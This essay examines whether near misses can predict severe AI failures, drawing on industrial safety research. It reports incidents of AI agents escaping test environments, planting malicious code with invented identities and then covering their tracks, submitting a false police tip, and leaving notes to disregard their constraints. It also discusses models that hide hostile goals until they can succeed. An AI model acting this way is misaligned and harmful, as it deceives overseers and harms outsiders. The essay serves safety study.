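# Learning from near misses to anticipate AI failures before they occur

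## What counts as a near miss in an AI system

A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to serious harm but did not. In 2026, for example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a hacking exercise to an AI agent, a language model with tools that let it act on a computer. The agent left the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project, inventing online identities to argue for accepting the code. The project's human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI knows of no harm that followed.

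Industries whose accidents are rare and disastrous have collected reports of near misses for decades, because near misses are far more common than accidents and people can learn from them with much less harm. Whether this would also help with AI depends on whether near misses predict severe failures. A "severe failure" here means serious harm, or an AI system acting well outside its operator's limits with real effects. It is easy to confuse three questions: whether a warning signal exists, whether it predicts anything, and whether anyone acts on it. For example, a log may contain a signal that predicts failures well but that nobody has read.

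### Close to what?

The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004) notes that people in air transport share an understanding of what a near miss is, such as two aircraft nearly colliding. Nobody has enough experience with AI agents yet to have a similar understanding, so we have to rely more on written definitions, which differ on what an event must come close to.

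In 2003, the US National Academy of Engineering brought together specialists from aerospace, aviation, chemicals, health care and nuclear power. Its committee defined precursors broadly in *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. In *A Note on Definitions* (2004), the academy described a near miss more narrowly, as "an almost complete progression of events" that one more event would have turned into an accident, and asked people not to use the two terms interchangeably. Gnoni and Saleh (2017) make the same distinction in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*. They treat an accident as a sequence running from a first abnormality to harm, a precursor as that sequence cut short at any point, and a near miss as the sequence cut short close to its end.

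For AI, a precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a possible path to a severe failure, whether or not anyone notices it. For example, a test network that someone mistakenly connects to the internet is a precursor as soon as it is connected, even if no agent has used it yet.

*Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) offers a rough formula for why a sequence stops before it becomes a severe event. The severe event equals the precursor, plus exacerbating factors, minus mitigating factors. If the sequence stopped, then something that would have made matters worse was missing, something that limited the damage worked, or both. In a near miss, the difference between the precursor and the severe event is small or flimsy. Luck protected people in both of Corcoran's examples, which are a driver who runs a red light at a busy junction and hits nobody, and a steam pipe that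 burst at the Millstone nuclear plant in the 1990s while the workers happened to be at lunch.

An AI case from July 2026 closely resembles the steam pipe case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in the Philadelphia police's tip form, hinting that it had seen a suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the message as spam and nobody investigated it. The spam filter happened to catch this one vague message, but it is a weak safeguard against fabricated evidence.

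The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sorts events by harm rather than by position in a sequence. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such an incident. Hazards include both near misses and general AI risks. This very broad category roughly covers precursors and near misses together, and it doesn't distinguish them by how close they came to causing harm.

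The OECD's public monitor shows how these definitions are applied. Its machine-written entry for *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) classes the finding as a hazard because the deception had appeared in research and nobody had reported actual harm. The entry for *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) instead attributes real unauthorised access to three organisations' systems directly to a malfunction, wording that fits the definition of an incident.

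The newest definitions are based on control. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. An "SI control incident" (SI is short for "super intelligence", the current administration's term) occurs when an agent does something significant and "uninstructed" that undermines the rules or safeguards by which its operator limits the task or keeps people overseeing it. The actions "may or may not affect an external party". A "control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

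The US near-miss is a step further from harm than the academy's, because it means coming close to losing control, and losing control may itself do no harm. The case of AISI's agent was a near miss when judged by harm, but a full control incident under the US guidance, which came out two months after AISI's disclosure. Both descriptions are fair. From here on, "near miss" keeps the older sense of closeness to serious harm, and "control near-miss" refers to the US term. The AISI case is slightly borderline as a near miss, since the agent dealt with a real person, though the effect it sought never came about.

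Two more terms describe measurements rather than events. A lagging indicator measures past failures. An example is the number of outside systems that a company's models broke into last year. A leading indicator changes before the failure it is meant to predict. The rate at which agents try to leave their test environments might be one, but only if it rises before severe failures occur.

### Three signals

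The AI events that people most often offer as warnings fall into three kinds, and in each a different safeguard does the protecting.

In a refused-then-complied episode, a model declines a request, then complies when the request is repeated or reworded. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying only the random seed and the "temperature" (how much chance enters the choice of words). On 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model, the response changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and compliance. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. The only safeguard was the model's trained refusal, which held completely in 3 of the 20 tries. No harm followed because the person asking was a researcher. The elicitation probability is the chance that one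 sampled answer to a fixed prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. For full compliance on this prompt, a crude estimate, pooled over the different settings, is 8 in 20.

A monitor flag is an alarm from an automated system that watches a model's outputs, reasoning or actions. AISI learned of its runaway agent when general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, Scientific American reports. The safeguard that worked was detection followed by human response, and people contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Not every flag marks a near miss, however. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* documents a monitor that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can halt a conversation. According to that documentation, a flag means the actions need review. It does not establish that the agent defied its instructions, and the monitor can also miss real problems.

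A partial exploit is an attack that completes some of the steps it needs and then stops or is stopped. AISI's agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, researched the project's maintainers, opened an account on the code-hosting site GitHub, proposed a change containing malicious code, and set up a second account that posed as another human and endorsed the proposal. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The attack still needed the maintainer's approval, so the safeguard was the judgement of one volunteer who was outside AISI and did not know about the test. AISI's fuller report, which Willison quotes, leaves it uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. This matters for judging the model's intentions, but not for judging how far the attack got.

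### Hard cases

An agent may try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, when its task cannot be solved inside it. Globaia's *The Risks* reports that the prescribed method could not work on 30 to 40 per cent of the targets in the OpenAI tests that led to the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face. A sceptic will object that such a test causes the misbehaviour, and that an agent with a solvable task would have stayed inside the sandbox.

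That may well be true, but in Corcoran's formula the impossible task is an exacerbating factor, so it matters how often agents will meet one elsewhere. They probably will often, since ordinary software breaks all the time. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model assigned to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department site, where it filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. An escape attempt in an unsolvable test therefore counts as a precursor, and its record should note the pressure that produced it. Under the US guidance, which makes no exception for tests, an attempt that gets past the controls is a control incident, and one that fails can still be a control near-miss.

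A model can also cross a boundary without affecting any outsider. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents turned an internal software repository into a message board, read one another's notes and acted on them. One agent took the others' failures as evidence that its own task was impossible. Under the US guidance, this is a control incident if the actions count as significant. Under the OECD's definitions, it is at most a hazard, and only if it could plausibly lead to harm. It could, because agents that mean to coordinate an attack need a channel, and these agents had made one. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a similar case, a dormant public wiki full of agents' posts, does not fit cleanly into any of the categories in the EU's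 code.

A jailbreak is a prompt that someone has built to get a model past its safety training. NIST, NSA and CISA define "uninstructed" to mean that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. They give two examples of what this excludes, which are prompt injection, where an attacker hides commands in material the model reads, and a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. By the same reasoning, a successful jailbreak is not a control incident, however bad the result. The exclusion makes sense for agencies that want to study systems that overstep their limits on their own. It would be a poor rule for anticipating severe failures in general, because people can do serious harm with a model that obeys them. Perset and Aranda count intentional misuse, so a jailbreak that could plausibly lead to harm is an OECD hazard. It also counts as a near miss here when serious harm was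 a foreseeable result, but jailbreaks need to be counted separately because a rise in them may mean only that more people are trying.

### What it means to predict

Corcoran asks whether any serious accident has ever lacked precursors and answers, in effect, hardly any. Suppose that is right. It still does not follow that precursors predict accidents, because they may be just as common where no accident ever comes. A signal predicts severe failure only if it appears more often before severe failures than otherwise. The likelihood ratio says how many times more often:

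$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{severe failure follows})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{no severe failure follows})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the signal carries no information. Multiplying the odds of failure before the signal by the ratio gives the odds after it. Here are some invented numbers for 1,000 deployments of an AI system, of which 10 end in severe failure:

| | Severe failure followed | None followed |
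|---|---|---|
| Monitor flag | 9 | 495 |
| No flag | 1 | 495 |

A flag raises the chance of failure only from 1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent, even though nine failures in ten came with one. Half of the uneventful deployments also had a flag, so the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8. If only 9 of the 990 uneventful deployments had shown a flag, and the left-hand column had stayed the same, the ratio would be 99 and a flag would mean a 50 per cent chance of failure.

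A list of close calls supplies only some of the events in the top right cell. Accident investigators fill in the top left. The bottom row stays empty unless someone also reviews the cases in which no signal appeared, and without it neither rate can be calculated. OpenAI's disclosures illustrate the problem. According to Forlini, a model left notes 27 times in one training run telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. An OpenAI researcher called this relatively infrequent, but judging that requires knowing how many runs the count was drawn from. For other behaviours OpenAI gave only "many" or no number.

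Some denominators exist. AISI found unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' sessions over five months, and IT Brief UK reports about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system, and none at the highest level in real use. As long as severe failures remain rare, an overall rate like this is a decent stand-in for the bottom half of the ratio. The top half is missing, and it can come only from severe failures that somebody has examined for earlier signals. Anthropic's figure of three breaches in more than 141,000 test runs, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*, is instead a lagging indicator. It has a good denominator and gives the frequency of the failure, but does not show what came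 before it.

Even when the data are available, two problems can distort the count. The first is hindsight bias, which the National Academy of Engineering's committee cautions against. Almost any oddity looks like a warning after an accident, so an analyst has to decide what counts as a signal before looking at the outcomes. The second is that people act on alarms. AISI shut its agent down, so nobody will learn what it would have done next. That case falls under "none followed" in the table, where a useful alarm looks the same as a false one.

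A warning's usefulness also depends on its lead time, the interval between the warning and the failure. A signal with an excellent ratio but a lead time of four seconds helps only a machine that can react in four seconds. The false homicide tip had the reverse problem, because the model sent it in July and Anthropic didn't notice until late September.

Safety researchers hold three main views on how much near misses can teach. According to the common-cause hypothesis, minor and severe failures have the same causes, so studying and eliminating minor failures helps prevent severe ones. Critics of that hypothesis argue that disasters result from combinations of conditions that everyday failures do not reveal, so small failures can become less frequent while the risk of a large one stays the same or grows. A third view, held especially by analysts of nuclear risk, treats a near miss as evidence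 only within a probability model. The model estimates the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, including the chance of a dependent failure, in which a single problem disables several safeguards at once.

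## The view that small failures share their causes with disasters

On the first view, near misses and disasters come from the same faults, and luck or a last safeguard determines which happens. The International Railway Safety Council's *Role of accident investigation at a time of improving railway safety* (2018) says without qualification that near misses "will have the same underlying causes as accidents". The American Institute of Chemical Engineers gives plant workers an example in a 2026 bulletin, the *Process Safety Beacon*, circulated by JOIFF, an organisation for industrial emergency crews. A maintenance worker started to unbolt a valve on a compressed-air line that was supposedly depressurised, and some pressure blew out. Nobody was injured, but the mistake that let the worker open a pressurised line could just as easily happen on a line full of chlorine.

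The National Academy of Engineering's committee lists three accidents that followed near misses: the Concorde crash, the Paddington train crash in London and the explosion at the Morton Salt chemical plant. In each case, some of the events in the near misses happened again in the accident. These cases show that small failures can share causes with disasters, but not how often they do, because the committee started from accidents rather than from near misses.

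### Two ratios and a claim about causes

The view goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company, who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Heinrich reviewed 75,000 cases for the book, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers. He estimated that of 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same person, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major injury. Nobody can check this estimate because the original data are not available.

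In 1969 Frank Bird, at the Insurance Company of North America, tried again with far more data, using 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury, Bird counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged only property and 600 incidents with no visible damage. He thought it foolish to spend all effort on the serious injuries when there were so many more of the other events to learn from.

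The common-cause hypothesis says that minor and major accidents have the same causes. People often confuse it with the claim that the ratio of minor to major accidents is stable, so that halving the minor ones will halve the major ones. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, a doctoral thesis (Wright, 2002), argues that researchers had confused the two for decades, claiming to test the hypothesis by counting accidents without ever comparing their causes.

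The ratio varies across industries. West German records gave an estimate of 70,000 near accidents for every death, which is hard to reconcile with either triangle. But small failures and disasters could still have the same causes. In Wright's example of a railway level crossing, a collision may happen because a warning light fails or a motorist tries to beat the train. Its severity depends on other factors, such as the train's speed and the number of passengers. A faulty light on a fast line will produce more deaths per collision than the same fault on a slow one, but repairing the light prevents collisions on both.

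A little algebra makes this clearer. Suppose that cause $i$ produces $n_i$ events a year, of which a share $s_i$ turn out to be severe. Then

$$\text{severe events per year} = \sum_i n_i s_i$$

The common-cause hypothesis requires that causes with a sizeable $s_i$ also produce minor events. It doesn't require every cause to have the same $s_i$, though people roughly assume this when they expect major accidents to fall in proportion to minor ones. Suppose a plant has 900 trips on the stairs a year, none of them severe, and 100 valve failures, of which 2 are severe. Halving the trips cuts the total from 1,000 events to 550 but prevents no severe events, while halving the valve failures cuts the total only to 950 but prevents one of the two severe events. A manager who looks only at the total will therefore choose to reduce trips, which is the wrong programme for preventing severe events.

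Wright reports that the safety researcher Andrew Hale reached a similar conclusion in 2000. Hale had found that almost all the lost-time injuries at a Dutch chemical plant happened away from the chemical process, for instance on the stairs. He proposed a separate pyramid for each type of event, and expected only near misses that could have become serious to share their causes with serious accidents. Critics of the whole view emphasize the gap between everyday injuries and process accidents, and their main example is the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery.

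I find no reason in the evidence to prefer the broader version.

Wright describes a study of 371 reported blood transfusion errors by Kaplan, Battles and Mercer (1998) that favours Hale's narrower view. Near misses that could have killed or injured someone had much the same mix of causes as errors that did, but among the most harmless cases, the causes of near misses and actual errors differed. The support is modest because the researchers set a very strict threshold for calling a difference real, which makes it easy to find none.

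Hale's version also requires someone to judge which incidents could have been serious, and people find this hard. When a railway reporting scheme asked staff to rate their own reports, they said a third of the incidents could have killed someone. The judgement also depends on location. If a train passes a red signal where the track layout makes a collision impossible, the railway records no potential for harm, though the driver may have made the same mistake as one who passes a red signal at a busy junction.

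### Testing the hypothesis on the railways

Wright then compared causes directly, using 240 incidents involving drivers at one UK train company between 1990 and 2000. Seventeen had caused death or injury, 25 had caused only damage and 198 were near misses. The records came from the company's formal inquiries, shorter investigations of trains that had passed red signals, and the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System (CIRAS). Wright also interviewed the people who had reported incidents to CIRAS. Wright coded each incident with one or more of 21 causes, ranging from lapses of attention to company culture. In a check on 14 incidents, two coders agreed on 78 per cent of the codes.

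Thorough investigations find more causes, and the serious incidents had received the most thorough ones: an average of 4.6 causes each, against 2.9 for near misses. Wright therefore compared each cause's share of the total. Only three of the 21 shares differed significantly, and all three were larger for deaths and injuries than for near misses:

- Errors from a lack of knowledge made up 10.2 per cent of the causes of deaths and injuries, and 2.3 per cent of the causes of near misses.
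- Poor training made up 7.7 and 0.7 per cent.
- Faulty procedures made up 16.6 and 6.9 per cent.

Wright called this "qualified support" for the hypothesis, and suspected that some of the differences came from the investigators. Managers ran the inquiries into serious incidents, and managers tend to look for problems with training and procedures. In 2004 Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf reported the test in a journal article.

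The support is weaker than "three out of 21" suggests. With only 17 incidents in the most serious group, the test could easily miss real differences. Wright also made the threshold for significance stricter to allow for the number of comparisons. This is sound practice when looking for differences, but it makes a hypothesis that predicts none easier to support. Technical causes, for example, made up about 5 per cent of the total for deaths and injuries and 14 per cent for near misses, a difference that would have passed the usual 5 per cent threshold. The sample also contains no uneventful journeys, so it can't show whether causes such as inattention are rarer when nothing goes wrong.

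Later tests had similar results and similar limits. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses on Dutch railways, using data on trains that had passed red signals. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, mapped the factors behind 16 serious near misses from French aviation reports, including those that had protected people. They judged that the results supported the hypothesis, but thought that accidents and near misses might differ in how the factors interact, which a list of causes would not show.

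### Do near misses predict deaths?

US mines must report certain dangerous events, such as roof falls and fires, even when nobody is injured, so researchers can test whether a mine's record in one year predicts a death there in the next. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) and *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) do this with data from 2000 to 2012. The later paper covers 27,466 mines. Unlike the railway studies, both papers include the mines and years in which nobody died.

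Each additional near miss was associated with an 8 per cent higher chance of a fatal event the following year. But larger mines have more incidents of every kind, and after Moore and colleagues adjusted for hours worked, the figure fell to 2 per cent, which was still statistically significant. The effect of less serious injuries fell to about 1 per cent and was not statistically significant. Whether the results formed a neat triangle depended on how the researchers defined severity.

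The mines' near misses and deaths were mostly of different kinds. Roof falls made up 73 per cent of the near misses but only 9 per cent of the deaths. Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors, accounted for 29 per cent of the deaths but less than half a per cent of the near misses. Perhaps badly run mines neglect both their roofs and their trucks, in which case the shared cause is bad management. Or perhaps the mines with many near misses are mainly underground mines, which may have more deaths per hour worked for other reasons. In either case, a mine that prevented every roof fall could still have haulage deaths.

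### How aviation collects near misses

The US created its Aviation Safety Reporting System because one airline's warning about a near miss had not reached other airlines. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

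The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over handling the reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew write to NASA about what went wrong. Its analysts can call them for details before removing names and adding reports to a public database. They also send out alerts about urgent hazards.

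Reporters get limited immunity. The FAA may not use a report to punish its author unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the penalty if the person reported to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years.

Wright's railway data suggest that fear of punishment makes reports less informative. A driver who passed three red signals lost the right to drive, and drivers under investigation said as little as they could. Of 116 investigations of passed signals, 26 (22 per cent) contained too little information to identify causes. Under 4 per cent of the confidential CIRAS reports had this problem, though Wright's own interviews must have helped lower that figure. Wright nevertheless advises against immunity, because everyone involved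 in an incident may then report it to protect themselves, which distorts the count.

It is much harder to show that the aviation reporting system has made flying safer. US airline accidents have become far rarer since the 1970s, but over the same period airlines also installed ground-proximity and collision warnings and changed how they train crews. Wright describes the general problem that organisations make several changes at once and nobody knows how long each takes to work. The number of reports doesn't settle the question either, since a rise may mean more danger or more willingness to report. The best evidence is the individual hazards that people fixed after a report. The Dulles crash shows what can happen when a warning stays inside one company.

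### The argument for AI

Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, applied this reasoning to AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023. Catalogues of AI incidents rely on media reports, which mostly cover harm that has already happened. Shrishak argued that people would learn more about prevention from near misses, because these show how somebody stopped a serious incident. Shrishak therefore proposed that developers and the organisations that use their systems should have incentives to share near misses through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system like aviation's.

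A 2026 opinion piece on Apolitical, a website for public servants, supports this view with an example from the English courts. Two legal authorities that did not exist appeared in submissions for the Crown Prosecution Service in an extradition case. The service said that generative AI may have invented them, but blamed inadequate checking. The false authorities passed from one document to another and went unnoticed through an early stage of the case, until someone spotted them before the main hearing. The service then reviewed 78 other cases the same lawyer had handled. The piece calls this response proportionate, but adds that a near-miss review should also ask whether other people doing similar work could make the same error, and whether a planned check would catch the next one or whether that would depend on somebody happening to question it.

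The argument for learning from AI near misses has four premises:

1. AI systems have many more near misses than severe failures, and people can detect and record them.
2. Investigators can work out what caused a near miss.
3. The same causes also produce severe failures. **This is the premise that needs evidence from machine learning.**
4. Developers and users can remove those causes, and will do so.

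If all four are true, studying near misses will prevent some severe failures.

The third premise is fairly safe to assume for causes that lie outside the model. Unchecked documents and wrongly connected test networks are failures of people and organisations, much like those on the railways, and there is little reason to expect an AI system's involvement to change how they occur. The mining results also suggest that a developer with many small lapses may be more likely to have a large one of another kind.

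Evidence about train drivers can't show whether minor and serious failures share a cause inside a model. Suppose a model cheats on programming tests, for instance by special-casing the answers, and its developer worries that it might one day sabotage the systems that monitor it. Training may have given the model a general willingness to break rules. In that case, the cheating is a warning of sabotage, and removing that willingness would reduce both. But training may instead have taught the model a narrow trick that works on programming tests, and then the developer could eliminate the cheating without reducing the risk of sabotage. The two possibilities look the same in an incident report, but researchers can distinguish them by training a model to commit a minor fault and then testing whether it also commits serious ones.

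## The view that disasters arrive by their own route

Critics of the common-cause hypothesis often start with Heinrich's ratio, because so many safety programmes rest on it. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, the safety consultant Fred Manuele (2011) doubts that Heinrich ever had data to support it. Heinrich wrote in the first edition of his book that all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second he changed this to accidents "of the same kind", and in the third he added that they involved the same person. He never explained the changes or mentioned new data. The fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, referred to a study of over 5,000 cases. By Heinrich's own ratio, more than 4,500 of those must have been accidents that hurt nobody, and firms rarely kept files on such events. The ratio also doesn't measure deaths, because Heinrich counted any injury that went to an insurer as "major".

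Heinrich could have been wrong about the ratio and still right about causes, so Manuele's evidence on trends matters more. US workers' compensation claims became less frequent between 1999 and 2003, but claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* (Martin and Black, 2015) reports a similar gap between injuries and deaths. Over 15 years, the US rate of recordable nonfatal injuries fell by 51 per cent, while the death rate fell by 25.5 per cent. Some of the same measures may have reduced both, but a manager who used the injury rate as a guide to deaths would have thought the risk of death was falling about twice as fast as it was.

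### Most injuries could not have killed anyone

Martin and Black studied incidents at seven multinational companies in industries such as mining, shipping and oil. They judged that 21 per cent of the reported cases had killed or seriously injured someone, or realistically could have. Among the less serious injuries, the share with this potential ranged from 10 to 36 per cent across the companies. An official injury log doesn't show which injuries had this potential. It records a broken foot whether the worker broke it on a rock in the car park or a forklift ran over it.

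Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities*, gives a matching figure of about 80 per cent for non-serious injuries that had little potential to be worse. Krause also describes seven companies, six of which supplied extensive data, so this is probably the same evidence rather than independent confirmation.

The causes differed too. In a sample of 90 cases, Martin and Black traced 42 per cent of the dangerous ones to breakdowns in life-saving rules and programmes, and none of the harmless ones. That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because such rules cover work that can kill, so a case that involves one will nearly always count as dangerous. The study also excluded explosions and accidents that killed several people, so it provides no evidence about the largest industrial disasters.

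In a later study of 38 construction incidents, *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same ...* (2024), experts judged the causes without knowing the outcomes. A missing physical safeguard contributed to all 13 serious or fatal injuries but only 1 of the 13 minor ones. A missing or ignored work plan contributed to 12 of the serious or fatal injuries and 3 of the minor ones. Familiar human failings, such as growing used to a risk, were about equally common in both groups.

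The study also included 12 near misses that could have been serious, and found no significant differences between their causes and those of the serious injuries. This is the best reply to the critics, but it is weaker than it sounds. The researchers defined these near misses as events with no physical safeguard and more than 1,500 joules of energy, roughly that of an adult falling two metres, so the near misses were bound to match the serious injuries on safeguards. The rates for work plans were 75 and 92 per cent, but with so few cases the true difference could be large or zero.

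Even so, the two sides partly agree. The construction researchers cite Bellamy's (2015) study of failed safety barriers in the Netherlands, which compared accidents involving the same type of hazard. It found that every cause of the fatal accidents also appeared in nonfatal ones, though in different proportions. Manuele, though hostile to Heinrich, accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a high-energy source is present, such as a vehicle or an electrical contact.

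### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 170-foot tower that separates hydrocarbons. They pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours with the outlet valve shut. The level gauge showed the liquid falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to go off. The tower overflowed into an old vent stack that had no flare to burn off the excess, and liquid shot out of the top of the stack. It formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling diesel truck probably ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15. Everyone killed was in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the base of the stack.

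BP's main measure of safety, the injury rate, had been improving. According to a 2007 report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining business in July 2004 that their rate was the "best ever". BP's formula gave a death the same weight as any other recordable injury, so the refinery's three deaths that year barely affected the rate. Meanwhile, leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's executives considered stepping in but held off because injury rates had improved.

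Texas City is strong evidence against judging the risk of an explosion by counting injuries, but much weaker evidence that disasters come without small failures, because many similar failures preceded the explosion. The stack had released flammable material eight times before, and BP had investigated at most two of those releases as safety incidents. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in over three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and the operators had not reported it. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

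The start-ups also illustrate the problem of likelihood ratios. Most of them had a high liquid level and ended safely, so a high level would have been a poor predictor of which start-up would explode. The high levels were still an excellent reason to repair the gauge and replace the stack.

### Measuring the right hazard

After the explosion, an independent panel criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) argues that this partly misdiagnoses the problem. A count of leaks is also a lagging indicator, and it would have served BP well. The injury rate was a poor guide because it mostly reflected hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower will overflow. Hopkins notes that nobody in the airline industry would judge the safety of flights by how often staff lose working time to injuries.

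An indicator also needs enough events to form a meaningful rate. A regulator can count deaths across an industry, but a single plant may go years without one, so its managers have to count more common events that can lead to fatal accidents. Some warnings are too rare to form a rate. Before the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, equipment had become abnormally cold, which the operator should have investigated even though it had happened only once.

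Hopkins separates measures of effort from measures of results. A plant can test every alarm on schedule and find that many don't work. An AI developer could likewise complete all its planned safety tests and report this as a success, while its models fail a growing share of them.

The American Petroleum Institute later issued a standard with a separate pyramid for leaks, fires and explosions. Oil IT Journal's *Chemical Safety Board public hearing on Macondo* reports that Hopkins went further at a 2012 hearing on the Macondo oil well disaster, calling for indicators specific to blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well.

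### Normal accidents

This approach only works if somebody knows what the hazard is. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems nobody will know. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators can't fully foresee, and they are "tightly coupled", meaning that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. Perrow held that such systems eventually have a severe accident, through a combination of faults that operators can't make sense of at the time. Williams (2021) explains this theory and applies it to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*.

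A made-up example shows why near misses might not help. Suppose a system has 50 trivial faults, and three of them would cause a disaster if combined. There are 19,600 possible sets of three, and an investigator who examines the faults one at a time will find each one harmless. If the investigator repairs one at random, the chance of preventing that disaster is only 3 in 50.

But by the same arithmetic, engineers can break the fatal set without finding it, since repairing 25 of the faults at random does so 88 per cent of the time. This assumes that repairs add no new faults, which is hard to guarantee in a complex system. Williams gives the example of adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run. Some of them suddenly started to oscillate after a long stable period, because the steady input during that period had given them too little information to keep their settings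 accurate. More complex controllers can reduce the problem, but they bring confusing problems of their own.

Texas City fits only half of the theory. Several tolerable faults combined, but people had foreseen the danger. The US workplace safety regulator cited a similar stack as unsafe in 1992, and BP's engineers proposed connecting the Texas City stack to a flare in 2002.

Supporters of a rival account, high reliability theory, point to organisations that have run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. These organisations train constantly, keep backups and let the people closest to a problem make decisions. Williams describes an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the theories. They note that an accident can be inevitable in the long run but still not happen before the system is retired. How long AI systems would run before such an accident is unknown,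 partly because developers replace them so often.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) accept the claim, based on normal accident theory, that severe incidents with general-purpose AI are inevitable over time. They treat this as a reason to collect reports of incidents, including near misses, since checks before release will not catch everything.

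### Why severe AI failures might have no small versions

The AI writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt development of the most advanced AI, give several reasons to expect little useful warning. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet. Wei and Heim make the more modest claim that new abilities may appear unexpectedly after a model's release and lead to kinds of incident that nobody anticipated.

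The argument assumes that some severe failures require an ability weaker models lack, that weaker models show nothing alarming without it, and that developers will release a model that has the ability before they recognise the danger. The first premise is surely true. The second is doubtful for failures that take many steps, because a model may manage some of the steps long before it can manage them all. AISI's agent, for example, did everything its attack needed except get the code accepted. Developers can also test for the separate abilities without waiting for an incident. These points don't help with a failure that depends on a single new ability nobody has thought to test for.

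A different argument concerns models that behave strategically. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would not make the clumsy mistakes that give people a chance to stop it. The reasoning also applies to less powerful systems, if four things are true:

1. The model has a goal that its developers would oppose.
2. It understands that a failed attempt would lead them to retrain it or shut it down.
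3. It can tell whether an attempt would succeed.
4. It can restrain itself until then.

The AI system would then appear safe until the severe failure, so a clean record would be no reassurance. This would happen even without a sudden jump in ability if the model became good at judging its chances of success before it became good at the attempt.

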